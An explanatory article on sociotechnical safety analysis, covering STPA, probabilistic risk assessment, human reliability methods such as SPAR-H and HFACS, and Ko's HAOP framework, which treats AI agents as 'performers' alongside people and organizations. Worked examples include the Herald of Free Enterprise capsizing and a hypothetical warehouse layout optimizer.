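# Humans, AI agents and organizations as performers in safety analysis

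## Safety analysis of systems made of people, machines and organizations

Safety analysis is the study of how a system can kill people or destroy something else of value, and of what would prevent it. Engineers analyse designs before anyone builds them, and investigators analyse accidents. The discipline developed around factories, missiles, aircraft and nuclear power plants. Most of the systems it covers are *sociotechnical*, meaning that the results depend on people, technology and organization acting together. A safe flight, for example, depends on pilots, mechanics, dispatchers, training budgets and regulators as well as a sound aircraft.

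*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a *loss* as anything of value that a system's stakeholders are unwilling to lose, such as a life, a vehicle, a space mission or a store of sensitive information. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss if surrounding conditions are bad enough. In the handbook's example of a nuclear plant, engineers cannot control the wind and may have no say over how close the nearest city is, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. The release is therefore the hazard, and the deaths downwind are the loss. This distinction keeps the analyst's attention on what designers can change. Under these definitions, brake failure is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself.

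*Work-as-imagined* is work as procedures describe it, and *work-as-done* is work as people carry it out. A gap between the two can make work safer. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) points out that operators have sometimes averted accidents by ignoring the prescribed procedure, and that operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant got into trouble by following theirs. But the gap can also be lethal. At the Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas release in 1984 killed at least 2,000 people, the operating manual required a refrigeration unit to run whenever the plant held methyl isocyanate, to keep the chemical at or below 5°C. To save money, the plant turned the unit off and usually stored the chemical at nearly 20°C. Managers raised the threshold of the temperature alarm from 11°C to 20°C to match, and staff stopped logging the tank temperatures. An analyst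 who relied on the manual would have missed these changes.

### Accidents in which nothing failed

In engineering, a component *fails* when it does not perform its intended function, as defined by its requirements. Many accidents can be explained by such failures. For example, moisture gets into a pressurized tank, the metal corrodes, the tank bursts, and fragments injure someone nearby. Leveson calls this a component failure accident. The obvious remedies are thicker metal, a protective coating or a relief device.

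Other accidents happen without any component failing. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in coastal Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Customers drove the cars onto ferries and switched off their engines. When the ferries moved, the device disabled the cars, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The device and the ferries both worked as intended, but nobody had considered how they would interact. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident.

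NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost in the same way. Its landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded, which was normal. The onboard software, following its specification, registered the signals as touchdown and shut down the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up. More reliable legs or software would not have prevented the crash. Leveson concludes from such cases that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Reliable parts can interact in unsafe ways, and designers can arrange for an unreliable part to fail into a harmless state.

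### Calculating the chance of an accident

The older and still very common way to analyse a system starts from failures. To draw a *fault tree*, an analyst begins with the unwanted event and works backward to the combinations of faults that would produce it. To draw an *event tree*, the analyst begins with an initiating event that sets off trouble, such as a broken pipe, and works forward through the success or failure of each safeguard. *Probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA) puts numbers on both. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along each sequence, then adds up the sequences that end in the same outcome.

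A small case with invented figures shows the arithmetic. A doctor orders a wrong dose, and the dose reaches the patient only if the pharmacist misses the mistake (event A) and the checking software also misses it (event B). Because both must happen, the two events meet at an AND gate, for which Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, gives the formula:

Pr(A and B) = Pr(A) × Pr(B given A)

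Let the pharmacist miss 1 wrong order in 100 and the software 1 in 10. If the two are independent, the pharmacist's lapse has no bearing on the software's, and the answer is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. With 200 wrong orders a year, a wrong dose gets through about once in five years. Now suppose that both rely on the same patient record, and that the record shows the wrong body weight. When the pharmacist misses a mistake, the software may then miss it half the time. The answer becomes 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one wrong dose every year. Neither checker has become any worse on average. (Had either miss been enough by itself, the events would meet at an OR gate, and the independent case would give 0.01 + 0.1 − 0.001 = 0.109.)

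Engineers first used fault trees in 1961, on a missile launch control system. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) recount in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that someone calculated the probability of getting astronauts to the moon and back early in the Apollo programme. The result was unacceptably low, and it put NASA off quantitative risk analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The NRC describes the *Reactor Safety Study*, a government study of October 1975, as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The nuclear industry took up PRA sooner than NASA did, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

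Experts still disagree about how far such numbers can be trusted for people and software. Leveson and Thomas argue that the calculation assumes failures are random events with a stable statistical pattern, and that neither humans nor software meet this condition. PRA practitioners do estimate probabilities of human error. They also don't simply assume that failures are independent, since the NRC notes that analysts pay particular attention to problems that can disable several components at once. But Leveson also objects that the shared cause may not be a failure. On an offshore oil platform, for example, budget pressure may lead a builder to use inferior materials in both the foundation and the structure above it, and that pressure is hard to represent in a tree of component failures.

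### From the careless worker to the whole system

What safety analysts study has changed considerably over a century. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues trace the change from Frederick Taylor's *scientific management* (1911), which broke work into its component parts, through a 1919 study of "accident-proneness", to Herbert Heinrich's 1931 domino model, in which an accident is the last domino in a row to fall. Until the 1960s, they write, these models led investigators to focus on individual behaviour and to look for a single root cause and someone to blame.

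The habit of blaming the operator continued after the models fell out of use, with fatal results in the case of the DC-10 airliner. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario, part of the cabin floor collapsed, and the pilot barely managed to land. Both federal investigators and engineers at the firm that had designed the fuselage recommended design changes. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and looked only for a way to stop handlers from forcing it. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris and 346 people died. The US aviation regulator did not order modifications that removed the hazard until after this second accident. Leveson cites the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's explanation that investigators so often stop at the operator because it is hard to continue tracing causes backward "through" a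 human being.

In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason distinguished slips (failures of attention) and lapses (failures of memory) from mistakes, in which a person carries out a plan as intended but the plan is wrong. He also described latent conditions, which are weaknesses that managers and designers build into a system long before an operator's slip exposes them. In his "Swiss cheese" model, an accident happens when the holes in successive layers of defence line up. This shifted much of the explanation for accidents from the operator to the organization, but it still explained them by holes in defences.

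The sociologist Charles Perrow had already argued, more pessimistically, in 1984 that some accidents are normal in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and affect one another quickly. Extra safeguards can even cause them. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as a safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan, broke off, blocked the coolant and led to a partial meltdown. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) accept Perrow's criticism of redundancy but not his pessimism, because designers can also remove hazards or loosen the connections between parts. Their reply seems fair, at least where designers are free to choose a simpler system.

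Rasmussen's 1997 framework covered everyone from the operator up to government. He applied the same thinking to the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sailed with its bow doors open and capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. The assistant boatswain, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The first officer normally stayed on deck to make sure they were closed, but that day he went up to the wheelhouse early to keep to the schedule, which was common practice. The captain could not see the doors and had no indicator light. Separate groups had earlier decided on the ship's design, berth, cargo and timetable. Each made reasonable decisions given the information it had, but none knew how its decisions affected the others'. In such conditions, Rasmussen wrote, "a quite normal variation in somebody's behavior can then release an accident."

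Two later approaches analyze the whole system but describe it differently. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) introduced STAMP, which treats safety as a control problem. Erik Hollnagel's FRAM represents the variability of everyday work and how it can add up. Leveson and Hollnagel also disagree about what safety engineers currently do. Hollnagel contrasts his "Safety-II", which studies how work goes right, with "Safety-I", which he takes to be their current practice. In *Safety III* (2020), Leveson replies that his description of Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to anything safety engineers have done for at least 70 years.

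### Three ways to treat an entity

These disagreements stem from a decision that an analyst makes about every entity in a model, often without saying so. The *Herald* is a useful example because the same few people and the same company look quite different depending on that decision.

The analyst can treat an entity as a background condition. According to the NRC, analysts doing the human reliability analysis in a PRA assess the probability of a mistake from factors such as training, procedures and the conditions expected during the event. The ferry's owner, Townsend Thoresen, would appear in such an analysis only as schedule pressure that makes the first officer more likely to skip the check. The company would make no decisions in the model, so it could not respond if circumstances changed.

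Alternatively, the analyst can treat the entity as a component that works or fails. Stamatelatos and colleagues stress that an outcome in a fault tree is binary. Human errors go into the tree in the same way as hardware and software faults. The first officer either confirms that the doors are shut or fails to, and the analyst assigns a probability to that failure. This makes calculation possible, but the analyst must decide beforehand what counts as failure. It also means that an officer who forgets once looks the same as one who leaves early every day because the timetable allows nothing else.

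The analyst can instead treat the entity as something that acts and whose behaviour varies. Stanton and colleagues describe a shift in the field from "human error" to "human performance variability", in which behaviour is no longer classed as correct or incorrect but seen as a range that the system has to accommodate. In this view, the first officer adjusts his work to the schedule, and leaving the deck early is an ordinary adjustment that usually does no harm. The company also acts, because it needs ships that load and unload fast and presses its officers to sail on time. The remedies then focus more on the timetable and a light in the wheelhouse, and less on the officer's diligence. The analyst gives up the simple error probability and has to rely heavily on judgement about which variations matter.

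Analysts can use any of these treatments without deciding what a person or a company really is, and they can mix them in one analysis. A PRA commonly treats the operator as a component and the employer as background. For most of the field's history, analysts had little need to defend this mixture, because everyone knew roughly what equipment, operators and companies were like.

An *AI agent*, meaning an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools without a human initiating each step, is harder to classify. If an agent prepares orders in a hospital pharmacy, an analyst could treat it as part of the pharmacist's working conditions, or as a component whose error rate comes from a test. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn against resting a safety case on such test results. They argue that good benchmark scores are necessary but describe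 a component, and accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) make a related point about misinformation. A test can show that a system produces false statements, but whether those statements mislead anyone depends on who reads them and in what setting.

The third treatment is to count the AI agent among the things that act. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, leans toward this view. He defines a sociotechnical AI system as a combination of technical artefacts, human agents and institutions, and models the AI within it as a controller, possibly alongside human controllers. Ko (2026), a safety practitioner, goes further in the framework *Human, AI, and Organizational Performance (HAOP)* and treats the AI as a third "performer" beside the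 human and the organization. Here and below, a performer is anything that acts in a work system, shapes its outcomes and adds its own variability; the term is not meant to imply moral agency. Which of the three treatments suits an AI agent? If it is a performer, how must analysts change the way they model the people who work beside it and the organization that deployed it?

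## When an AI system counts as a performer and not a tool

Ko counts an AI system as a performer once it has enough influence over the work around it, whatever its technical design. The idea comes from Human and Organizational Performance (HOP), an established school of workplace safety.

HOP is a reaction against safety programmes that treat workers as the problem to fix. Todd Conklin stated its five principles in a 2019 book, and Ko restates them in the HAOP white paper. First, error is normal. People forget, misread and get tired, so designers should keep predictable mistakes from becoming catastrophes. Second, context drives behaviour. People do what makes sense to them given their goals, knowledge and immediate pressures, which the safety researcher Sidney Dekker calls *local rationality*. Third, blame fixes nothing, because it hides the conditions behind an event and discourages people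 from reporting the next one. Fourth, learning is vital, and most of it can come from studying ordinary work, because the conditions that produce failures also produce successes, which are far more common. Fifth, how leaders respond matters, because people will tell a manager about other problems only if the manager meets mistakes with curiosity instead of punishment.

These principles are mostly about people, but they also involve the organization, because it supplies much of the context. Ko emphasizes what an organization measures. A company may sincerely want less risk, but if it counts only recordable injuries, its staff will try to lower that count. Some employers assign injured workers to restricted duties on site to avoid recording a "lost-time" incident. Ko sees the same pattern at Amazon, which scrapped a leaderboard of employees' AI use in May 2026 because people were trying to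 raise their scores.

Critics of HOP complain that it leaves nobody accountable, since any failure becomes the fault of "the system". Ko attributes this to companies that adopt the slogans without the substance. Ko does acknowledge that HOP has no vocabulary for software that classifies hazards, routes work or filters the warnings a supervisor sees. An investigator trained in HOP asks how the situation looked to the worker. Ko also asks how it looked to the AI and what the organization designed the AI to optimize.

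### The definition and the threshold

HAOP is a working paper by Ko, a health and safety manager with 20 years' experience in manufacturing. Ko published it independently in May 2026, revised it on 14 June, and by July was citing a Version 3.0, archived on the research repository Zenodo. The definitions and the test below follow the June revision, which contains arguments, a scenario and a worksheet but no trial of the method. Nobody appears to have published an empirical test of HAOP, so there is no evidence yet that it prevents accidents, or even that two analysts using it would classify the same system in the same way.

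Under Ko's definition, a performer acts, shapes outcomes and introduces variability. People do this through judgement and adaptation, AI systems through ranking, routing, prediction and tool use, and organizations through budgets, metrics, procurement and the trade-offs they tolerate. Ko calls the organization the "containing" performer because it sets the conditions in which people and AI work. In *The Third Performer*, a trade-magazine article, Ko (2026) tightened the definition slightly to require that a performer bring its *own kind* of variability.

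The definition of a performer is very wide, so classifying an AI system depends mostly on the threshold between tool and performer. An AI system remains a tool while it has a narrow role supporting a bounded human task, and people start it and review its output. It becomes a performer when it materially shapes the sequence, priority, visibility, recommendation, approval, routing or execution of work. Ko admits that the line is somewhat blurry. Ko's rule for doubtful cases, given in *Governing the second performer* (2026), an early page of the framework's website, is to govern the system as a performer.

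A system can count as a performer without being autonomous. Even a program that only sorts a list can qualify, although Ko remarks that the line is easier to see with an agent that works for hours without a human prompt. A system can also meet the conditions for both a tool and a performer. For example, a person may start a program and review its output while the program determines what that person looks at first. Ko's wording implies that influence then determines the category. If so, adding a human reviewer is not enough to keep a system in the tool category, and many products that companies now describe as "assistants" would not count as tools.

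Ko draws this distinction because the performers fail differently. After an accident, an investigator is supposed to recognize the "failure signature" before asking who was responsible.

| Performer | What it does, in Ko's shorthand | Failure signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Adapts | Limited attention; local rationality; fatigue; growing used to bad conditions; silence; over-reliance on automation; overload from constant adapting |
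| AI | Optimizes | Optimizing the wrong signal; "confident incompetence" (fluent, decisive output that is wrong); blindness to context; faulty specification; degraded or over-compressed data; speed and scale that amplify an error |
| Organization | Signals | Metrics that contradict the stated objective; gaps in accountability; buying AI before setting rules for it; oversight in name only; accepting deviations as normal; compliance for show; controls without enough resources |

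Ko also coins the term *cognitive overrun* for the position of a worker who is still formally responsible for verifying AI output that comes too fast or is too dense or ambiguous to verify. Ko puts this on the human list, although the cause is how much the AI produces and how many reviewers the organization pays for. Other entries are also hard to assign to one performer. An AI system optimizes the wrong signal because somebody specified that signal, and organizations grow used to bad conditions much as people do. Ko calls mixtures *compound drift*, in which people adapt to pressure, the AI optimizes the wrong thing and the organization rewards the result, while everything still appears to work. The lists seem more useful as reminders of what to look for than for identifying which performer failed.

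One entry on the AI list does describe a clear practical difference between AI systems and people. People usually drift towards danger slowly enough for somebody to notice an anomaly and step in. Ko argues that an AI system acting on a distorted picture of the workplace can cause serious consequences before the people around it have adapted.

### A warehouse fire

Ko illustrates the framework with a scenario that came from a fire captain. It is hypothetical, not the record of a real fire.

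An AI system controls the layout of a warehouse to increase storage capacity and throughput. It continually packs goods more tightly and reassigns space as demand changes. Each change is small, and the warehouse looks efficient on the dashboard, but nobody has built fire protection requirements into the system. Over time, the clear space around the sprinklers falls below the required minimum, exit routes narrow at busy periods, and combustible goods become concentrated, all without triggering an alarm. When a fire starts, the goods obstruct the sprinklers, people take longer to get out, and the concentrated fuel makes the fire grow faster.

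Every part of the warehouse does what its designers intended, so this would be a component interaction accident in Leveson's sense. Ko gives the organization a central role because it chose the objective and the success metric and approved the system without making fire protection a hard constraint. But Ko also insists that this differs from ordinary human drift. A crew under pressure to fit more in might block the sprinklers too, but one of them might feel uneasy and say so. The optimizer has no such reaction and stops only at a constraint. That contrast is fair for a layout optimizer, which really does have a quantity to maximize. This also makes it a convenient example for a framework that sums up AI in the word "optimizes".

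Ko's True Function Test uses nine questions to determine whether a workflow produces the safety outcome people claim for it or only a representation of safety, such as a green dashboard or a completed checklist. Ko calls the second result a "fake function". For the warehouse, the answers would be roughly as follows.

| Question | Answer for the warehouse |
|---|---|
| 1. What outcome do people claim for the system? | More storage capacity and higher throughput |
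| 2. What signal does it actually optimize? | Use of space and movement of goods |
| 3. What human judgement does it rely on? | That of the people who set the objective and would have had to think of fire; later, that of anyone on the floor who notices an obstructed sprinkler |
| 4. What may the AI do without human initiation, review or intervention? | Rearrange the stock continuously |
| 5. What organizational incentive shapes people's behaviour and the AI's optimization? | A success metric that rewards efficiency |
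| 6. Where does verification occur before the output has consequences? | Nowhere in the scenario |
| 7. Who has authority to stop the workflow? | The scenario names nobody |
| 8. What would failure look like before harm occurs? | Shrinking sprinkler clearance, narrower exits, concentrated fuel |
| 9. What weak signals would the system probably erase? | A long series of small losses of clearance; a worker's unease about a crowded aisle |

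The danger shows up in the last four answers but not in the first two. Ko tells analysts to look for a gap between the claimed outcome and the optimized signal, but the warehouse has no such gap, because the company wanted throughput and got it. It is also unclear whether anyone would run the test, because Ko wrote it for "safety workflows" and a company that buys software to arrange its stock is unlikely to consider that a safety workflow.

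Question 8 is probably the most valuable of the nine, and it also depends most on who answers it. Someone has to know that sprinklers need clear space around them. A group of programmers and operations managers could answer every question honestly and still leave out fire. Ko does not offer the test as a certificate of safety or a complete method. It is also the only diagnostic available so far. According to the framework's current website, HAOP's *Human, AI, & Organizational Performance*, the public release consists of the white paper and a worksheet for working through the questions performer by performer, and other tools are still in development.

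The answers lead to fairly ordinary remedies. The warehouse needs a clearance limit that the optimizer cannot violate, and a person or system must compare the actual racks with that limit. Ko calls this kind of comparison *state grounding*, which means checking the AI's information against present conditions before its output takes effect. It differs from *source grounding*, which ties an AI system to approved documents such as manuals and regulations. A system with only source grounding could quote the fire code correctly but have no information about how high the boxes are stacked today.

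### Four systems at the threshold

Ko's example of a tool is a program that summarizes documents. A safety manager who asks it to summarize a long inspection report can check the summary against the report. Chai and Railton (2025) reach a similar view for a different reason in *Agency in Humans and AI*, where they describe early chatbots that summarize documents on command as systems that only react to prompts. But if the same program condenses every near-miss report in a company and managers read only the summaries, it affects what they can see. Ko treats it as a warning sign when weak signals turn into "low-resolution summaries" before anyone with authority sees them. An analyst can't tell from the software alone whether it is a tool or a performer, and has to find out who still reads the reports.

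A tool that ranks inspection reports by urgency is meant to shape priority, but whether it does so "materially" depends on how many reports the inspectors can read. The order changes little if 40 reports arrive in a week and the inspectors read them all by Friday, but if 400 arrive and they read only 50, the ranking determines which hazards nobody looks at. The same program could therefore change from a tool to a performer if the company laid off some of its inspectors.

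An analyst would have to classify Patty, Burger King's OpenAI-powered headset assistant, function by function, because it is a tool in some functions and a performer in others. Durbin (2026), in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*, reported a trial in 500 US restaurants, and The Jerusalem Post reported plans to extend it to 7,000 North American locations by the end of 2026. Employees can ask Patty for recipe steps, ingredient quantities and instructions for cleaning equipment, according to Food On Demand's *Burger King tests AI headsets that measure worker friendliness*. Patty is a tool when it answers these questions, because the worker asks and then acts on the answer. But Patty also alerts managers to low stock and monitors drive-through orders for phrases such as "please" and "thank you", which feed into a measure of friendliness. It is a performer in these functions because they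 shape what managers see.

Sources disagree about whom Patty measures. Ko says it scores the individual worker. Burger King says, according to The Jerusalem Post, that the measure covers each location and is not a personal score, and *Burger King pilots AI chatbot* (Ellichipuram, 2026) likewise describes managers checking how their outlet performs. Patty crosses the threshold on either account, so the threshold does not capture a difference that matters considerably to the person wearing the headset. It is better to ask, as Ko does in a later article, whether the organization has configured the AI to watch the person or the work. The same headset could watch the work, for example by warning of a slippery patch on the floor.

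An autonomous coding agent is the clearest case of the four. Given a task, it reads the code, edits files, runs commands and tries again when something breaks. It executes work, and it can produce different results when given the same task twice. Chai and Railton also count coding agents such as Claude Code among the systems that perceive and act, though only in a digital environment. Under Ko's threshold, the agent is still a performer even if a developer reads every change before it goes live. If the changes come quickly enough, the developer could experience cognitive overrun.

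The threshold therefore applies to uses of software rather than to products. This is sensible for safety purposes, but it means that a vendor's description is not enough to classify a system, and that a classification can become outdated even if the software doesn't change.

### Thermostats and dashboards

Influence alone is too broad a test for what counts as a performer in safety analysis, because it admits so many things that it gives the analyst no guidance on where to look. A thermostat affects the conditions in which people work, and a dashboard affects which problem a manager notices first, so both would seem to qualify. Timaite and Castelle explain in *Agents without Agency* that the sociologist Bruno Latour counted anything that makes a difference as an actor, including a hammer, a basket and a door closer.

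HAOP's definition partly defends it, since it requires variability as well as influence. This excludes a working thermostat, which switches on at the same temperature every day and whose behaviour an analyst can describe completely. Ko could also attribute a plain dashboard's influence to the organization, whose managers chose the numbers on it. But the threshold does not mention variability. A program that sorts inspection reports by a fixed rule shapes priority without adding variability of its own, so it passes the threshold but arguably fails the definition. Ko does not say which should prevail.

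Chai and Railton suggest treating agency as a matter of degree. They list seven capacities: representing the environment, pursuing goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, choosing among those actions, planning and self-monitoring, learning from outcomes that differ from expectations, and doing all this without external control. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of them. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks the floor for dust has a few, and they compare its agency to that of a sponge larva looking for a place to settle on a reef. An agent that looks up film times and reviews, considers its user's tastes and buys a ticket has considerably more.

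A profile like this gives some idea of how hard it will be to list a system's behaviour in advance. An analyst needs to know this when choosing whether to model the system as a component with a failure rate or as something that acts and varies. A fixed sorting rule can go into a fault tree even if a great deal depends on it, but a coding agent fits there much less well. The profile does not measure danger, so the warehouse optimizer might score quite low and still cause a fire. An analyst would do better to ask about influence and unpredictability separately than to cover both with one label.

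### Anthropomorphism and blame

Calling software a performer may encourage people to think of it as a colleague. Ko shares this worry and warns against describing AI systems as tired, confused or careless. Such language makes a design or governance problem sound like bad behaviour by the machine, so people trust the system too much before a failure and misdiagnose the failure afterwards. The advice is good and easy to apply to the warehouse. An investigator who is told "the AI ignored fire safety" will look for a flaw in the AI, whereas one who is told "nobody gave the optimizer a clearance limit" will turn to the people who set it up.

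But Ko does not consistently follow the advice. "Confident incompetence" sounds like a description of a bad employee, and the white paper calls algorithms "active team members". The extra question for investigators is how the system *looked to* the AI. (Ko calls Patty "she" deliberately, to show that Burger King chose a human name and a warm voice, which make measurement feel like coaching.) If Ko slips into this language despite warning against it, safety staff who have picked up only the word "performer" probably will too.

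The objection about blame is more serious. Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is a status others ascribe to a system, not a property it has, and that this status is inseparable from accountability. In their view, others can praise or blame an agent, and it has rights to act and duties to fulfil. They compared six definitions of an agent from AI research in the mid-1990s. In all six, the agent controls its behaviour, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's definition includes any element of accountability. They think this omission suits the companies that now sell AI agents, because if the public believes that the model acted, it may blame the model and not the firm that built it. They use the term "agency washing" for the possibility that the law could treat AI agents as persons and companies could escape liability for what their products do.

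Chai and Railton are more willing to treat AI agents as accountable. They point out that corporations are artificial agents too, and that the authorities can fine them or break them up without supposing they have moral feelings. They think the law could hold AI agents accountable in much the same sense. The comparison seems weak where the makers' liability is at stake. A fine works on a corporation because the corporation has money and its owners want to keep it. An AI agent has no money of its own, so somebody else would have to pay. Legal scholars cited by Timaite and Castelle describe such an agent as "inherently insolvent" and argue that the existing rules on vicarious liability, under which one party answers for the acts of another, remain relevant.

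Ko replies to this kind of objection that "performer" is a functional term, not a moral one. The AI acts and its behavior varies, but accountability belongs to the people and governing bodies that control it, and the organization should record who they are before the system goes live. This largely meets Timaite and Castelle's concern. They object to granting agency without accountability, and Ko does not give the AI the moral standing it would need to take the blame. But Ko cannot control how other people will use the word. After an accident, a company could report that "the AI performer" had failed and leave out the record of who controlled it. Ko's planned tool for drawing up that record is still in development.

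Ko is more concerned that the nearest employee will get the blame and the extra work. In the spring of 2026, Starbucks withdrew an AI inventory tool across North America after persistent errors. Until then, Ko writes, staff had to catch and correct its miscounts on top of their original jobs.

The limited evidence on how people assign blame is mildly reassuring. Tilo (2026), in *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?*, reported that workers blame leaders and safety teams, not employees, when unreviewed AI safety documents cause an injury. Timaite and Castelle cite an experimental study by Stuart and Kneer which suggests that people tend to look for a human to hold accountable when a robot does harm. But these findings come from workers and experimental subjects, and a company's lawyers, who often have a say in how the accident report describes what happened, have other motives.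 The functional definition is defensible as long as an organization names a responsible person for each thing the AI may do. Otherwise, a company could blame the "AI performer" much as McDonnell Douglas blamed the baggage handler after the first DC-10 accident.

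## How the human is modelled

When a company uses an AI agent, the main safeguard is often a person who has to check its output, so a safety analyst needs to know how often that person will miss a fault. Nuclear engineers have asked much the same question about control-room operators since the 1960s, and the discipline of *human reliability analysis* (HRA) grew out of that question.

HRA estimates the probabilities of human error used in a PRA. The analyst breaks a job down into tasks and gives each one a *nominal* error probability, the chance that a person fails at it under ordinary conditions. The analyst then adjusts this figure for *performance shaping factors*, conditions such as time pressure, training or a confusing display that make failure more or less likely. The result is a *human error probability*, which goes into the fault tree.

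THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), which Alan Swain developed from the early 1960s, set this pattern. Its handbook lists nominal error probabilities for small actions such as reading a gauge. Swain also distinguished errors of omission, such as leaving out a required step, from errors of commission, or doing the wrong thing (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, 2025). Such tables suit routine procedures better than thinking. Hollnagel's CREAM (Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method) therefore starts from the situation. The analyst rates nine conditions, which together indicate how much control the person has, from "strategic" (time to plan ahead) down to "scrambled" (the next action is close to random). Each level has its own range of error probabilities.

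The NRC's 2005 SPAR-H method made the work much quicker by reducing it to two nominal values and eight factors. The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS, is based on a model of cognition. The analyst considers separately how someone could fail to detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do, act, or coordinate with another team.

### A reviewer with too little time

SPAR-H is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose a coding agent delivers a change with a fault, and a developer has to notice the fault. The analyst first decides whether the task is diagnosis, with a nominal error probability (N) of 0.01, or action, with 0.001. Finding a fault in someone else's work is diagnosis, so N = 0.01.

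The analyst then rates available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes. A factor in its ordinary state has a multiplier of 1. If the developer has barely enough time (10), the change is highly complex (5) and stress is high (2), the combined multiplier is F = 10 × 5 × 2 = 100. Multiplying N by F would give exactly 1, or certain failure, and one more adverse factor would give a probability above 1, which is impossible. When three or more factors are adverse, the analyst therefore uses a corrected formula:

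HEP = N × F / (N × (F − 1) + 1) = 1 / 1.99 ≈ 0.50

This formula multiplies the odds of failure instead of the probability. Odds of 1 to 99 become 100 to 99, so the developer misses the fault about half the time. The analyst may then use formulas from THERP to raise the probability of failure again if an earlier failure makes this one more likely.

The calculation is good for comparing remedies. If the developer had enough time, only two adverse factors would remain, so the correction would no longer apply and the result would be 0.01 × 10 = 0.10. But the result is sensitive to the analyst's judgement. Rating the change as moderately complex (2) instead of highly complex (5) would lower it from the original 0.50 to 0.29.

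*The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) notes that the SPAR-H manual does not clearly explain where its multipliers come from, and traces most of them to THERP. An analyst who applies them to a software developer is therefore using figures meant for nuclear plant operators. *Neural Network Based Human Reliability Analysis Method in Production Systems* (Jamshidi and Sadeghi, 2021) objects that the multipliers stay the same whatever the system or environment, and that any errors in them compound when the analyst multiplies them together.

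### Classifying errors without numbers

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) is a set of categories for investigators who want to know why an accident happened and may have no use for a probability. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it around 2000, largely from accidents in US military aviation, by naming the holes in Reason's layers of defence. An analyst might fill in its four levels for the *Herald of Free Enterprise* like this.

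| Level | What the analyst records | The *Herald* |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors and violations by the people closest to the accident | The assistant boatswain does not close the bow doors; the first officer leaves the deck early |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | The state of the people, their equipment and their surroundings | The captain cannot see the doors and has no indicator light |
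| Unsafe supervision | Poor planning or oversight; known problems that nobody corrects | Leaving the deck early has become common practice |
| Organizational influences | Resources, culture and working procedures | The company presses its officers to sail on time |

The categories make the investigator look past the boatswain, which McDonnell Douglas failed to do with the baggage handler. They also let an airline or a navy code hundreds of accidents and see which categories recur. But the analyst still describes everything as a shortcoming of some person or department. An AI agent also has no obvious level. If an agent handed faulty work to a reviewer, the analyst would probably put the agent under preconditions, as part of the technology around the reviewer, and so treat it as a background condition.

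### Behaviour that made sense at the time

Dekker and other critics object to both approaches because the analyst starts by calling something an error. If behaviour is locally rational, "error" is a judgement that somebody else makes after learning the outcome. Officers on the *Herald* had also left the deck early on days when the doors did get closed, and the same behaviour then counted as keeping to the schedule.

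Xiao, Zhu and colleagues cite estimates that human failure is responsible for 50% to 90% of accidents, depending on the industry, but they warn that the label "human error" tends to hide how systems fail. For example, the US road safety agency attributed 94% of crashes to drivers, and people have often quoted this figure as the share caused by human error. But the agency was recording the immediate reason for each crash, which is often just the last failure in a chain.

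Skipping a check can be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model reviewed financial statements, but the same arithmetic applies to a person. Checking every line of a statement takes 27 minutes, and each error that gets through loses 10 hours. A full check therefore saves time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. If 2% do, the reviewer spends 27 minutes to save an expected 12. Someone who skips the full check at that error rate is making the right choice, but will still let through up to two faulty drafts in every hundred. An investigator who looks into one of those drafts will see only that the reviewer "failed to check".

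People who use AI describe their own behaviour in similar terms. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users and found that how closely they checked depended on the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Repeated success made checking seem less worthwhile, and one user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

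Local rationality is the better guide to what an organization should change. If people skip checks because checking seems to take more effort than it saves, reminding them to be careful won't achieve much, but making the check quicker might. However, local rationality doesn't provide an estimate of how many faults will get through, and a manager deciding whether one reviewer is enough needs at least a rough number. The claim that error exists only in hindsight is also too strong. Someone who means to press one button and presses another will usually call that an error at once, whatever happens next. And if an agent's code violates a written requirement, it is wrong before anybody runs it. HRA is most defensible in cases like these, where someone can define the right answer in advance.

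### How often people miss an AI system's mistakes

Experimenters can define the right answer in advance by planting the mistakes themselves. After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks each to complete with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks. In another third it had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in the rest it had a silent defect that the checks missed. They told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

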